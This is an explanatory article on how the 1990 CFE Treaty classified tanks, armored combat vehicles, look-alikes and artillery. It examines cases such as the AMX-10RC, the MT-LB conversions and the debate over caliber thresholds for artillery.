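The French AMX-10RC and the Italian Centauro both have wheels and a 105 mm gun in a turret. The French army already had the AMX-10RC when the parties signed the treaty in 1990, whereas Italy was still developing the Centauro. The treaty's measurements for tanks refer only to tracked vehicles, and its clause on wheeled vehicles covers only those "entering into service". A wheeled vehicle already in service in 1990 therefore could not count as a tank, whatever it weighed.

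The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's summary omits this time restriction. According to its report, wheeled vehicles count as tanks if they meet the other criteria, which makes the rule seem to cover the vehicles of 1990 as well.

The date limit may have made little difference to the AMX-10RC. At about 16 tonnes with fuel and ammunition aboard, it would have been too light to count as a battle tank anyway. The other wheeled vehicles on the heavy armament list, such as the British Saladin and the French ERC 90 Sagaye, are lighter. Neither the date limit nor the weight threshold required any existing wheeled vehicle to move to the tank list.

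The Centauro is heavy enough for the weight test to affect its classification. The parties had agreed to treat it as a tank once the Italian army received it, so every Centauro in service would count against Italy's maximum level for tanks. If it had been classified as a heavy armament combat vehicle, Italy could have added it without giving up any tanks, but would have needed a share of NATO's limit of 1,500 such vehicles.

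The treaty does not settle whether a later upgrade could have made the AMX-10RC count as a battle tank. If France had added enough armor to take its unladen weight past 16.5 tonnes, France could have argued that it was still a heavy armament combat vehicle, because the type rule keeps every version of a listed vehicle in that category. Another state could have replied that the rebuilt vehicles were entering service and met all the criteria for a tank.

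### How the negotiators reached the numbers

NATO began the talks without a category for vehicles like the PT-76 or the AMX-10RC. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, NATO's proposals in May 1989 covered main battle tanks, artillery and armored troop carriers, which included personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles. A light tank that weighed too little to be a main battle tank and carried no infantry seems to have fit none of these categories.

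The parties worked on definitions during the third round of talks, which ended in October 1989. In the fourth, which ended in December, NATO proposed dividing tanks and armored combat vehicles into subcategories, each with its own limit. The Warsaw Pact's draft definition of a tank, as Houser reproduces it, described a vehicle with high firepower and cross-country mobility that engaged armored and other targets mainly with its gun. The draft definition did not specify a weight or caliber.

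Eastern negotiators insisted that any wheeled or tracked combat vehicle of at least 13 tonnes should count toward the ceiling of 20,000 tanks. They objected to NATO's proposed subcategories because they feared that the West could build large numbers of gun-armed vehicles outside that ceiling.

On 8 February 1990, NATO put forward new texts. In Hansard's *nato arms definitions*, the British minister William Waldegrave explained that these reflected Western efforts to meet the Warsaw Pact's concerns. To include more vehicles, NATO had lowered its weight limit to 13 tonnes for tracked tanks and 20 tonnes for wheeled ones. It had also introduced a limit of 1,500 on the lighter vehicles with comparable guns.

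NATO thus accepted the Eastern figure for tracked vehicles but insisted on a higher one for wheeled vehicles. According to Houser, the West wanted France and Italy to be able to build wheeled gun vehicles without destroying main battle tanks to make room for them. The AMX-10RC would probably have counted as a tank under a 13-tonne threshold, while a 20-tonne threshold clearly excluded it. The benefit to Italy is less clear, since the finished Centauro weighs about 25 tonnes loaded and might have exceeded even the higher figure.

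The table compares these positions with the final text. The drafts in Houser's report give weights in metric tons but do not specify unladen weight, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with the treaty's.

| Point at issue | Eastern position, early 1990 | NATO position, early 1990 | Treaty, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight of a tracked tank | 13 tonnes | 13 tonnes | 16.5 tonnes unladen |
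| Minimum weight of a wheeled tank | 13 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 16.5 tonnes unladen |
| Minimum gun caliber of a tank | None in the draft definition | 75 mm | 75 mm |
| Minimum weight of a heavy armament combat vehicle | No such category in the draft | More than 7 tonnes | 6.0 tonnes unladen |
| Ceiling on heavy armament combat vehicles, per group | Objected to NATO's structure of sub-limits | 1,500 (Hansard) or 3,000 (Houser) | 1,500 |
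| Ceiling on these and infantry fighting vehicles together, per group | Soviet Union resisted a limit | 14,000 | 18,000 |

The final weight of 16.5 tonnes looks like a compromise because it is exactly halfway between 13 and 20, but Houser's account ends in April 1990 and the White House analysis does not explain the figure. Compared with NATO's February text, the threshold rose for tracked vehicles and fell for wheeled ones. The higher tracked threshold probably helped states with light tracked tanks, including the Soviet Union with its PT-76 and any Western army that still had the French AMX-13. The lower wheeled threshold served the Eastern states' interest in counting heavy wheeled vehicles, to Italy's disadvantage. France benefited because the AMX-10RC stayed out of the tank category.

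Caliber seems to have been easier to settle. NATO's February draft already had the 75 mm minimum, and the treaty kept it. The draft specified a rotating gun mounted in a turret, while the treaty requires only a gun with 360-degree traverse, which would also cover a gun on an external mount above the hull.

Houser says NATO proposed a limit of 3,000 heavy armament combat vehicles for each group, while Hansard gives 1,500. Hansard is the better evidence because Waldegrave was speaking for a government that took part in the talks and his figure matches the treaty's, whereas Houser relied on secondary reports. Houser puts NATO's existing stock at 2,000, so a limit of 3,000 would have let NATO add 1,000 vehicles, while a limit of 1,500 meant cutting 500, assuming that the later changes in the weight thresholds left the stock about the same. The lower minimum weight of 6.0 tonnes brought more of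 the lightest gun vehicles under the cap.

The Soviet Union gained more from the broader limit, which covered infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles together. NATO had proposed a cap of 14,000 for each group, at a time when the Soviet Union alone had 19,000 infantry fighting vehicles. The final limit of 18,000 was still below the Soviet stock, but it spared the Eastern group up to 4,000 further reductions.

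The overall ceiling on armored combat vehicles also changed. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that NATO's first proposal would have allowed each side 28,000 of them. FAS's excerpt quotes him as concluding that the treaty went well beyond that proposal, but the limit for this category rose to 30,000. The two figures are not quite comparable, because NATO's first proposal covered only troop carriers and the final category also included heavy armament combat vehicles.

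### Keeping count of the subcategories

Each additional limit meant governments had another total to track. Houser listed problems the United States would face in carrying out the treaty, and asked how it could track infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles separately for every country in both alliances. He also asked whether officials could find a quick way to determine which equipment a definition covered.

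Houser proposed a central database under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. It would record the type, location, military unit and owner of every vehicle in the two subcategories, and warn officials when American stocks or NATO's combined total came close to a limit. Inspection reports and notifications of changes would update it. Houser was planning for a treaty that did not yet exist, so his report is evidence that specialists expected difficulty, but it does not show how often the count went wrong.

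Part of the difficulty was that the limit of 1,500 applied to a whole group. A NATO member could not tell how close the alliance was to the ceiling without adding the other 15 members' figures to its own. States exchanged detailed figures every year, but between exchanges they had to report a change in a unit's holdings only if it was 10 percent or more, according to the White House documents.

Closely related vehicles could also be confused. The AMX-13 is a heavy armament combat vehicle, while the AMX-13 VTT, from the same French family, is a personnel carrier. Spain's BMR-625-90 is also a heavy armament combat vehicle, and its BMR-600 is a personnel carrier. If an army fitted a 90 mm gun turret to a personnel carrier and removed the infantry seats, the group would have one more vehicle to count against the limit of 1,500. The army's total of armored combat vehicles would stay the same,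 so an inspector who checked only that total would not notice the change.

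## Troop carriers and the vehicles that look like them

Every vehicle in the CFE Treaty's armored combat vehicle category carries infantry, except heavy armament combat vehicles. The treaty divides these troop carriers into two types. An armored personnel carrier takes soldiers to the battle, while an armored infantry fighting vehicle also has a gun heavy enough to support them there. Armies had rebuilt thousands of both types as command posts, radio stations and repair vehicles, so the negotiators also needed a rule for vehicles that no longer carried troops.

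### The two definitions

Both vehicles must meet the general definition of an armored combat vehicle. Beyond that, the wording of Article II in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition differs as follows.

| | Armored personnel carrier | Armored infantry fighting vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Transporting a combat infantry squad | "Primarily" transporting a combat infantry squad |
| Built-in weapon | "As a rule", less than 20 mm | A cannon of at least 20 mm, "sometimes" with an anti-tank missile launcher |
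| Firing from inside | Not mentioned | Troops can "normally" fire from behind the armor |
| Place in the army | Not mentioned | Principal weapon of armored, mechanized or motorized infantry |

Personnel carriers did not count toward the limit of 18,000 on fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles, so a state with a borderline vehicle had a reason to call it a personnel carrier. The distinction also affected storage. The Soviet Union could store up to 800 armored combat vehicles in the southern part of the Leningrad Military District, but if it stored all 800, at least 500 had to be personnel carriers.

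The Protocol on Existing Types gives calibers for very few vehicles, so most of those below come from general knowledge. In 1990 the threshold of "at least 20 millimetres" conveniently separated troop carriers from fighting vehicles. The Soviet BTR-60, BTR-70 and BTR-80 carriers had 14.5 mm machine guns, while the lightest guns on the fighting vehicle list, those of the German Marder and the French AMX-10P, were exactly 20 mm and so just met the threshold.

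The qualifiers made the definitions more flexible but less precise. Britain's Warrior has no ports through which its infantry can shoot, but the word "normally" allows it to be on the fighting vehicle list. "As a rule" causes more trouble, because it makes the personnel carrier's light weapon typical rather than required. A vehicle that carries a squad and has a 30 mm cannon therefore meets the fighting vehicle definition but does not clearly fail the personnel carrier definition.

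The Protocol lists the version of the British AFV 432 with the bigger gun, the 30 mm Rarden, separately as an infantry fighting vehicle, as it does with the Dutch YPR-765. Later versions had no such entry, including the BTR-80A, which Russia made in the 1990s by putting a 30 mm gun on the BTR-80. The BTR-80A is an infantry fighting vehicle by its gun, but the type rule makes every version of the BTR-80 a personnel carrier unless the Protocol names it as a look-alike. The phrase "as a rule" also gives an owner a textual reason to keep classifying it as a carrier. The parties could have resolved the conflict by adding the BTR-80A to the fighting vehicle list, but that required consensus.

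### The BMP-1 and the BMP-3

The Soviet BMP-1 has a 73 mm gun and the BMP-3 a 100 mm gun. Both guns are far above the 20 mm threshold, and the treaty has no upper limit on the gun of an infantry fighting vehicle. Both vehicles also carry a squad, so they are on the fighting vehicle list.

The BMP-3's classification depends on the infantry squad it carries. The vehicle has tracks and a turret that turns through 360 degrees, and it weighs about 18.7 tonnes loaded, so its unladen weight must be close to the treaty's 16.5-tonne minimum for a tank. Without the squad, it would certainly meet the measurements for a heavy armament combat vehicle and might even meet those for a tank. Because both definitions exclude troop carriers, the Soviet Union could acquire BMP-3s without using its group's allowance of 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles, although each one still counted toward the limit of 18,000.

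The BMP-1 would not have been a heavy armament combat vehicle in any case, since its 73 mm gun is below the 75 mm minimum. Its reconnaissance version, the BRM-1, shows a gap in the definitions because it has the same gun but carries scouts and their equipment instead of an ordinary squad. It is listed as a fighting vehicle in the same entry as the BMP-1. The American M3 Bradley is a similar case. It has a 25 mm gun and room for only two scouts in the back, and the Protocol lists it with the squad-carrying M2.

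| Vehicle | Main gun | Carries a squad | 1990 list | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTR-80 (Soviet Union) | 14.5 mm | Yes | Personnel carriers | Weapon below 20 mm |
| Marder (Germany) | 20 mm | Yes | Fighting vehicles | Gun exactly at the threshold |
| Warrior (United Kingdom) | 30 mm | Yes | Fighting vehicles | Gun size; firing ports are not essential |
| BMP-1 (Soviet Union) | 73 mm | Yes | Fighting vehicles | No upper limit on the gun |
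| BMP-3 (Soviet Union) | 100 mm | Yes | Fighting vehicles | The squad keeps it out of the heavier categories |
| M3 Bradley (United States) | 25 mm | No | Fighting vehicles | Named on the list |
| Scimitar (United Kingdom) | 30 mm | No | None | Gun too small for a heavy armament combat vehicle |

The Scimitar was a British reconnaissance vehicle from the same family as the Scorpion. It had a smaller gun and carried no infantry, so it fit none of the three subcategories and was not limited by the treaty. A scout vehicle with a gun between 20 and 75 mm was limited only if the parties had listed it by name or if it was a version of a listed troop carrier.

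### What makes a look-alike

A look-alike must share a troop carrier's chassis and outward appearance, have no cannon or gun of 20 mm or more, and be constructed or modified "in such a way as not to permit" the transport of a combat infantry squad. A personnel carrier is defined as a vehicle designed to carry a squad, so a vehicle designed for other work but with enough room for a squad meets neither definition. An example is a command version with two radios and an otherwise empty cabin. It would still count if it was a version of a listed carrier.

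Look-alikes still have armor, engines and cross-country mobility, so they meet the general definition of an armored combat vehicle. The article-by-article analysis the White House forwarded to the Senate with the State Department's report treats them as special exceptions to the troop carrier definitions. Its rule that the general definition takes precedence would seem to bring look-alikes back into the count. To exclude them, the analysis relies on the Protocol, in which the parties expressly listed look-alikes as equipment the treaty does not limit.

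The treaty has no look-alikes of tanks or heavy armament combat vehicles. The list for personnel carriers has well over a hundred entries, including command posts, artillery observation vehicles, recovery vehicles and a version of the OT-64 labelled "PROPAGANDA" in the Protocol. The much shorter list for infantry fighting vehicles covers rebuilt versions of the British Warrior and three Soviet vehicles, the BMP-1, BMD-1 and BRM-1. To exclude a BMP-1 from the count by converting it into a command vehicle, a state had to remove both the 73 mm gun and the room for infantry.

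A look-alike can still carry powerful weapons. The condition on armament covers only cannons and guns, and the list of look-alikes includes vehicles with anti-tank missiles, such as the British Striker and the TOW version of the American M113, and carriers for 81 mm mortars. The parties evidently did not regard a missile launcher or a mortar as a "cannon or gun". The Protocol lists the M106, an M113 with a 107 mm mortar, as a look-alike but classes its mortar as artillery, so only the mortar counts toward the treaty's limits.

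### Ambulances

The treaty placed fewer requirements on ambulances than on look-alikes. Article II excludes personnel carrier ambulances from the treaty, so states did not even have to supply photographs of their interiors.

The exemption mentions only personnel carriers, so on a literal reading an ambulance on the chassis of an infantry fighting vehicle would have to qualify as a look-alike. More seriously, Article II does not define an ambulance. It does not require stretchers, medical equipment or a red cross, nor does it require that the vehicle be unable to carry a squad. The negotiators had a humanitarian reason for exempting ambulances, but they gave other states little means of telling a real one from a troop carrier that its owner called an ambulance.

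### Looking through the doors

According to the American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' site, states had to supply interior photographs to assure the other parties that look-alikes were not limited weapons. Inspectors could compare a photograph showing map tables and radio cabinets where the benches would normally be with the vehicle in front of them.

The Protocol on Inspection gave inspectors the right to determine that a declared look-alike could not carry a squad. They could require the escorts to open its doors and hatches, then look in from outside. They could use flashlights, and take measurements with a tape measure to resolve an ambiguity. If a doubt remained, they could record it in the inspection report with a photograph.

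Inspectors had no right to climb into the vehicle, and the inspected state could cover equipment it wanted to keep secret, such as a radio. From the rear door of a command vehicle, an inspector could see whether it had benches, how much floor was clear and roughly what shape the covered objects had, but not what was under the covers. The inspector also could not test whether a cabinet was fixed firmly enough to stop soldiers from removing it in a few minutes.

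Another weakness was in the briefing that inspectors received on arrival. The escorts had to state how many look-alikes were at the site, but they did not have to explain why that number differed from the latest notification, as they did for tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, aircraft, helicopters and bridge-layers. If 50 of a unit's look-alikes had disappeared since the last report, the escorts did not have to account for them.

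### The MT-LB

The largest test of the look-alike rule was the MT-LB, a lightly armored tracked vehicle that can carry troops, haul cargo or tow a gun. According to the American analysis, the Eastern European states used it as a personnel carrier, as did the Soviet Union in its northern regions, where it moved well over snow and ice. But the Soviet army used most of its MT-LBs as tractors for anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit.

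The Soviet negotiators insisted that the MT-LB should not appear in the Protocol or be subject to the treaty at all. Their argument was reasonable, since a gun tractor does not normally carry troops. NATO's difficulty was that an MT-LB with its seats in place could tow a gun one day and carry infantry the next, so a count based on use would have depended on the owner's own account.

In the end, NATO accepted a Soviet proposal. The Soviet Union would modify the MT-LBs it used as tractors so that they could no longer carry a squad, and it would count the rest as personnel carriers. A footnote to the Protocol sets out the modification:

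1. Remove the infantry seats on the left side.
2. Weld ammunition racks to the side and floor of the vehicle at six points or more.

The result was a look-alike called the MT-LB-AT. The footnote describes the change as exceptional and allows it for no other vehicle, and only within 40 months of entry into force. The American analysis calls the footnote effectively a reduction procedure, but it lets states do the work away from the declared reduction sites where they destroyed other equipment, so an army could use its own workshops.

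The Soviet Union then reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs were unmodified on the day of signature. The other 8,900, or 87 percent, did not count toward the treaty's limits. That figure implies that Soviet workshops had finished nearly all the work before the treaty was signed, although the footnote allowed more than three years for it. When the Soviet Union reported the figure, no other state yet had the right to inspect the vehicles.

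### The effect on the Soviet ceiling

The Soviet Union declared 29,348 armored combat vehicles in November 1990, according to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Its maximum level was 20,000, the most the treaty allowed any one state. The table compares the agreed outcome with the outcome if either side had got its way completely, assuming that the declared total includes the 1,300 unmodified MT-LBs.

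| | No MT-LBs count | 1,300 count, as agreed | All 10,200 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet armored combat vehicles | 28,048 | 29,348 | 38,248 |
| Maximum level | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Reduction liability | 8,048 | 9,348 | 18,248 |

These results are approximate, because the Soviet Union corrected its data in February 1991, but the proportions are clear. Counting every MT-LB would have almost doubled the number of armored vehicles that the Soviet Union had to remove. The agreed outcome was much closer to the original Soviet demand, and required Moscow to remove only 1,300 more vehicles than if the MT-LB had been excluded altogether. NATO mainly gained information, because the Soviet Union had to report the modified vehicles and let inspectors look inside them.

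The parties used the same method again in 1991. The Soviet Union had left the weapons of its naval infantry and coastal defense forces out of its count, and the other 21 signatories objected. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, an American commentary, the Soviet Union agreed on 14 June 1991 to compensate for those weapons by removing a further 1,725 armored combat vehicles. It would destroy 972 of them or convert them to civilian use, and turn 753 MT-LBs into look-alikes by taking out seats and welding in racks. The naval infantry also had 753 armored combat vehicles, so numerically the look-alike conversions offset that whole force.

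The 753 were among the MT-LBs that counted at signature. Once the Soviet Union modified them, 547 of the original 10,200 would still count.

### How reversible the change was

American officials described the modification in three ways. The analysis of the Protocol states that the modification removes the vehicle's troop-carrying capacity as effectively as the changes to many Western look-alikes. The commentary on the 1991 settlement, also on the Federation of American Scientists' site, states only that the change "reduces the number of troops that can be carried". A US official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that conversion made personnel carriers unsuitable for military operations.

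The second description is the most accurate. The footnote covers the removal of only the left-hand seats. An ordinary MT-LB carries about eleven passengers, so a converted one probably had room for about half that many. Whether that is a "combat infantry squad" depends on the size of a squad, which Article II does not specify. The official's statement to the newspaper is too strong, because the MT-LB-AT could still tow anti-tank guns, which is a military operation.

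A mechanic could easily undo the changes to a single vehicle. The engine, tracks, armor and machine gun were unchanged, and the footnote did not require the army to destroy the seats it had removed. Cutting six welds and bolting a bench back in place would probably take only hours. By contrast, a tank that a state had cut up or smashed could not be restored.

Restoring thousands of vehicles in secret would have been harder. The other states knew how many MT-LB-ATs each unit was supposed to have, and any of them might have sent inspectors to look through the rear doors. The army would also have needed soldiers to fill the vehicles. But inspections were limited in number, and a state preparing for war could have done the work in the last days before an attack, when discovery no longer mattered much. Without inspections, the welds protected very little against a surprise attack.

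NATO was in a weak position to demand permanent changes to every look-alike, because Western armies would then have had to rebuild or count hundreds of their own vehicles, such as M113 command posts. These also kept their engines and armor, and a workshop could fit them with benches.

### Disputes over look-alikes and ambulances

Later American complaints concerned how states labeled their vehicles. The Arms Control Association, citing the US government's annual compliance report, says Russia left more than 180 armored combat vehicles out of its data for July 1997 by marking them as ambulances. That is about one percent of the 20,000 the treaty had once allowed the Soviet Union, so the military effect was small. But the case shows why a state might want to use the ambulance exemption. A vehicle declared as a look-alike still appeared in the data, and inspectors could have its doors opened,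 a right that did not clearly extend to vehicles declared as ambulances.

The complaint was still open in 2010. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) lists it among several older issues with Russia, two of which also concern look-alikes. Russia had failed to declare look-alikes that the Protocol required it to report. It had also reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later stopped reporting them at all. The second practice was potentially more serious because it could free space under both the overall ceiling and the limit on fighting vehicles.

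The department also recorded an "apparent failure" by Armenia to declare all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a relative of the MT-LB. Other states cannot track an undeclared look-alike or easily tell whether it still lacks its seats. Nobody was accusing Armenia of exceeding a ceiling with these vehicles, since look-alikes do not count toward one.

These are the findings of one government, which calls the Armenian omission apparent but presents the Russian practices as established. New evidence was hard to obtain by then. Russia had refused all inspections since December 2007, so no foreign inspector could ask to see inside a disputed vehicle on Russian territory.

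### The Mastiff

The troop carrier definitions also had to cover vehicles that nobody had in mind in 1990. Britain bought the Mastiff, a heavy six-wheeled patrol vehicle, to protect soldiers from mines and roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. It fits the existing definition of a personnel carrier because it has armor, can drive off-road and carries eight soldiers besides its crew, even though it looks more like an armored truck than a BTR-80.

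A Mastiff can have a machine gun or a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. The launcher is well over 20 mm, but a grenade launcher is not normally called a cannon, so it need not make the Mastiff an infantry fighting vehicle. The loose qualifier "as a rule" allows the vehicle to remain a personnel carrier with either weapon.

The British Ministry of Defence (2017) reported that the number of Mastiffs in its count under the treaty rose from 72 to 222 between January 2016 and January 2017, the main reason for an 11 percent rise in Britain's armored combat vehicles. The ministry did not explain the increase, which need not mean that Britain bought 150 new vehicles. Its figures cover only equipment in the United Kingdom, Germany, Cyprus and Gibraltar, so a Mastiff that returned to a British depot from a place such as Afghanistan would enter the count that year even if it was a decade old.

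The 150 additional Mastiffs counted toward Britain's maximum level just as 150 Warriors would have. But because they were personnel carriers, they did not count toward NATO's limit of 18,000 infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles.

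## Artillery and the 100 mm threshold

The CFE Treaty's artillery category has only one numerical test, a caliber of 100 mm or more. The same threshold applies to a mortar that a jeep can tow and to a rocket launcher on a heavy truck.

### Direct and indirect fire

A tank crew normally uses direct fire, against targets it can see. In indirect fire, the gun crew usually can't see the target because it is behind a hill or many kilometers away. An observer reports the target's position, the crew calculates a direction and an elevation, and the shell travels in a high arc. The observer then reports where the shell landed so that the crew can correct its aim.

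Many large guns can fire both directly and indirectly. A howitzer crew can lower the barrel and shoot at an approaching tank, and some tank crews can fire over a hill. The treaty therefore defines artillery as large-caliber systems that engage ground targets with "primarily" indirect fire. As with tanks, the White House analysis ranks this description above the measurements that follow it. The 125 mm gun of a T-72 exceeds the 100 mm threshold, but the T-72 is not artillery because it mainly uses direct fire.

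The definition covers five kinds of weapon:

- guns, which have long barrels and fire on a fairly flat path
- howitzers, which have shorter barrels and fire in a higher arc
- pieces that combine the characteristics of both
- mortars, which are short, simple tubes that fire bombs at a steep angle
- multiple launch rocket systems

In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition of the treaty, the lists of existing types run from 100 to 203 mm for guns and howitzers, from 107 to 240 mm for mortars, and from 110 to 300 mm for rocket launchers. Weapons of exactly 100 mm count, including some Skoda howitzers with model dates as early as 1914.

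Artillery has no sub-ceilings like those for armored combat vehicles, so a group could fill its allowance of 20,000 pieces with any mixture of the five kinds. Some classification problems therefore had no effect on the count. The Soviet 2S9, for instance, is a 120 mm weapon on an airborne troop carrier's chassis that can fire both shells and mortar bombs. The Protocol on Existing Types lists it as a howitzer, but it would count the same if it were listed as a mortar.

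### One caliber line for very different weapons

Caliber is the width of the barrel or launch tube. It is a poor guide to a weapon's range and does not indicate how many rounds the weapon can fire at once. The weights and ranges below are approximate and come from general knowledge.

| Weapon | Caliber | Weight | Range | Pieces counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L16 mortar (United Kingdom) | 81 mm | 35 kg | 5.5 km | 0 |
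| 2B14 mortar (Soviet Union) | 82 mm | 40 kg | 4 km | 0 |
| 2B11 mortar (Soviet Union) | 120 mm | 210 kg | 7 km | 1 |
| Light Gun (United Kingdom) | 105 mm | 1.9 tonnes | 17 km | 1 |
| M-109 self-propelled howitzer (United States) | 155 mm | 25 tonnes | 18 km | 1 |
| BM-21 launcher with 40 rockets (Soviet Union) | 122 mm | 14 tonnes | 20 km | 1 |
| Smerch launcher with 12 rockets (Soviet Union) | 300 mm | 44 tonnes | 70 km | 1 |

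A 120 mm mortar weighs less than one percent as much as an M-109 howitzer, yet each counts as one piece of artillery. A state with too much artillery could therefore meet part of its reduction liability by scrapping old mortars instead of howitzers.

Inspectors can check caliber easily, unlike a vehicle's weight. The 100 mm threshold also falls between the standard mortar sizes of 60, 81 or 82, 107 and 120 mm, so in 1990 hardly any mortar was close enough to the threshold to cause a dispute.

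Designers could still avoid the limit by choosing a caliber just under 100 mm. Poland later developed the M-98, a 98 mm mortar, and the unusual caliber suggests that its designers had the treaty in mind.

A mortar's caliber also matters when it is mounted on a vehicle. The 107 mm mortar on the American M106, a look-alike, counts as artillery, but the Protocol also lists an M106 with an 81 mm mortar, which does not count at all. Replacing the larger mortar with the smaller one would not by itself reduce an army's total, because the 107 mm mortar would still count after the crew removed it from the vehicle.

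### The Soviet 100 mm antitank gun

The last clause of the artillery definition covers weapons that did not exist in 1990. It counts any "future" large-caliber direct-fire system with an effective secondary indirect-fire capability toward the artillery ceilings. According to the White House analysis, this includes antitank and antiaircraft guns that can also serve as ordinary artillery. Without the clause, a state could have developed an antitank gun that doubled as a howitzer and acquired it without limit.

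The word "future" reflects the compromise that kept the Soviet 100 mm antitank gun off the artillery list. The gun could fire indirectly but, according to the analysis, was relatively inaccurate when it did.

The analysis calls the gun the "T-10", apparently by mistake. Its usual designation is T-12. An American text from about 1989 in the National Security Archive refers to "T-12 100mm guns" among Soviet antitank weapons. The Soviet T-10 was a heavy tank with a 122 mm gun.

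The Soviet BS-3, also a 100 mm gun that could fight tanks, is on the artillery list as a field gun. From general knowledge, the BS-3 could fire about 20 km and the T-12 only about 8 km. Since their calibers are the same, the list must treat them differently because of how well each gun performed as artillery.

The exclusion was useful to the Soviet Union, which did not have to declare how many T-12s it had.

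The treaty does not specify the range or accuracy at which indirect fire becomes "effective". If an army had given its T-12s new ammunition and sights that made them as accurate as howitzers, the parties could have disputed whether the rebuilt weapon was an existing one or a new one, as with an upgraded AMX-10RC. The type rule would not have settled this because the T-12 is not a listed type.

Read literally, the clause might apply to a new tank with a 120 mm gun that could fire accurately over a hill. The tank would then count toward two ceilings. But the American analysis mentions only antitank and antiaircraft guns, and the parties probably did not want to count one vehicle twice.

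### Why the line might be at 100 mm

Neither the treaty nor the White House analysis explains the choice of 100 mm, but the treaty's aim of preventing large offensives suggests one reason. The definition describes artillery as essential support for combined arms formations, which combine tanks, infantry and other troops. An 81 mm mortar usually supports a single infantry battalion. It can be deadly at short range, but it would contribute much less than heavier artillery to a breakthrough by several divisions.

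The number of weapons probably mattered too. Before the negotiations, each alliance published an estimate of the artillery on both sides. The first two rows below come from the US Defense Department via Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the third gives the figures declared under the treaty.

| Count | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's figures, 1988–89 | 43,400 | 14,458 | 3.0 to 1 |
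| Warsaw Pact's figures, January 1989 | 71,560 | 57,060 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Declarations at signature, November 1990 | 26,953 | 20,620 | 1.3 to 1 |

The Eastern estimate of NATO's artillery was almost four times NATO's own. The magazine cites stored equipment as one example of what the two sides counted differently. A lower caliber threshold in the Eastern count would explain more of the gap, since the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* shows that this category included mortars, which infantry units have in large numbers. NATO's 1990 declaration was much closer to its own earlier figure than to the Eastern estimate.

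The difference also affected which side appeared to have an advantage. NATO's figures showed a threefold Eastern superiority, while the Warsaw Pact's showed near parity. The ratio in 1990 was also near parity, but by then the Soviet Union had moved equipment beyond the Urals and East Germany had left the Warsaw Pact, so it does not prove that the earlier Eastern figures were right.

A lower threshold would also have made cheating easier. Soldiers can take an 81 mm mortar apart and store the barrel, mount and baseplate in a small room. According to the White House documents' summary of the inspection rules, inspectors could not freely search small containers or structures with doors less than two meters wide. The inspected state had to declare whether these held any treaty-limited equipment and take steps to satisfy the inspectors that its declaration was true. If 81 mm mortars had counted,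 states would have had to give such assurances for many more cupboards, crates and sheds.

The 100 mm threshold reduced this problem but did not remove it. A 120 mm mortar can also be taken apart to fit through a narrow door. Even the 105 mm Light Gun is only about 1.8 meters wide when ready for towing, so an army could have put a weapon with a range of 17 km in a building that inspectors had no automatic right to enter.

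### The UN Register's move to 75 mm

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, set up in 1992, is a voluntary system for governments to report their imports and exports in seven categories of weapons each year. Its artillery category originally had the same 100 mm threshold as the CFE Treaty, but in 2003 a group of government experts recommended lowering it to 75 mm.

The experts' report (United Nations, 2003) gives a practical reason for the change. A 75 mm threshold would include 81 and 82 mm mortars, which armed forces and other fighters had used widely in recent conflicts, particularly in Africa. Only 6 percent of African member states had reported to the Register for 1998 and 32 percent for 2001, the lowest participation of any region. Participants at a workshop for West African states had suggested that a lower caliber threshold for artillery could make the Register more relevant to them.

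The experts also considered lowering the threshold to 35 mm. That would have raised the question of where artillery ended and light weapons began, and the UN had adopted a separate program of action on light weapons in 2001. Earlier expert groups had discussed changes to the Register's categories in 1994, 1997 and 2000 without reaching agreement.

A low threshold is less burdensome in the Register than it would have been in the CFE Treaty, because a government that reports a shipment of mortars does not have to destroy any or open its storerooms to foreign inspectors. The Register was also easier to change. Cuba requested separate votes on parts of the resolution adopting the experts' recommendations, according to a United Nations summary, but the General Assembly could settle the matter by voting. Changing the CFE Treaty's threshold would have required every party to agree.

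### What 81 mm mortars add to a count

Some governments also report the weapons their own forces hold. The Dutch return to the Register for 2021, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report of international conventional arms transfers*, shows how much difference the lower threshold can make.

| Dutch artillery in 2021 | Counted from 100 mm | Counted from 75 mm |
|---|---|---|
| PzH 2000 self-propelled howitzers, 155 mm | 48 | 48 |
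| M-109 self-propelled howitzers, 155 mm | 6 | 6 |
| Brandt mortars, 120 mm | 55 | 55 |
| Brandt mortars, 81 mm | 0 | 168 |
| Total | 109 | 277 |

Lowering the threshold from 100 mm to 75 mm multiplies the Dutch total by about two and a half. Half of the weapons counted under the 100 mm threshold are howitzers, but four out of five counted under the 75 mm threshold are mortars. Someone who saw only the total of 277 might greatly overestimate the army's long-range firepower.

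The Netherlands reported no artillery imports or exports that year. Its 81 mm mortars appear in its return to the Register only because the government volunteered data on its holdings. The return is not a CFE declaration, so it may include weapons outside the treaty's area of application.

If NATO's armies in 1990 had owned small mortars in the same proportion, a 75 mm threshold would have raised their declared total from 20,620 to about 52,000. One army's equipment three decades later is weak evidence for all of NATO, but the result shows how a lower threshold could produce a figure as high as the Warsaw Pact's estimate of 57,060. Under that threshold, states would have had to report and update the locations of tens of thousands more weapons.

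### The Florence agreement

After the wars of the early 1990s, former Yugoslav states signed an arms control agreement in Florence on 14 June 1996 that followed the CFE Treaty's model (Konstanty and Schreiber, *OSCE Magazine*, 2006). It set limits for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, Croatia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina with its two entities. According to the Serbian Ministry of Defence's *The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control* (2021), it covered the same five categories of weapons as the CFE Treaty but counted artillery from 75 mm rather than 100 mm.

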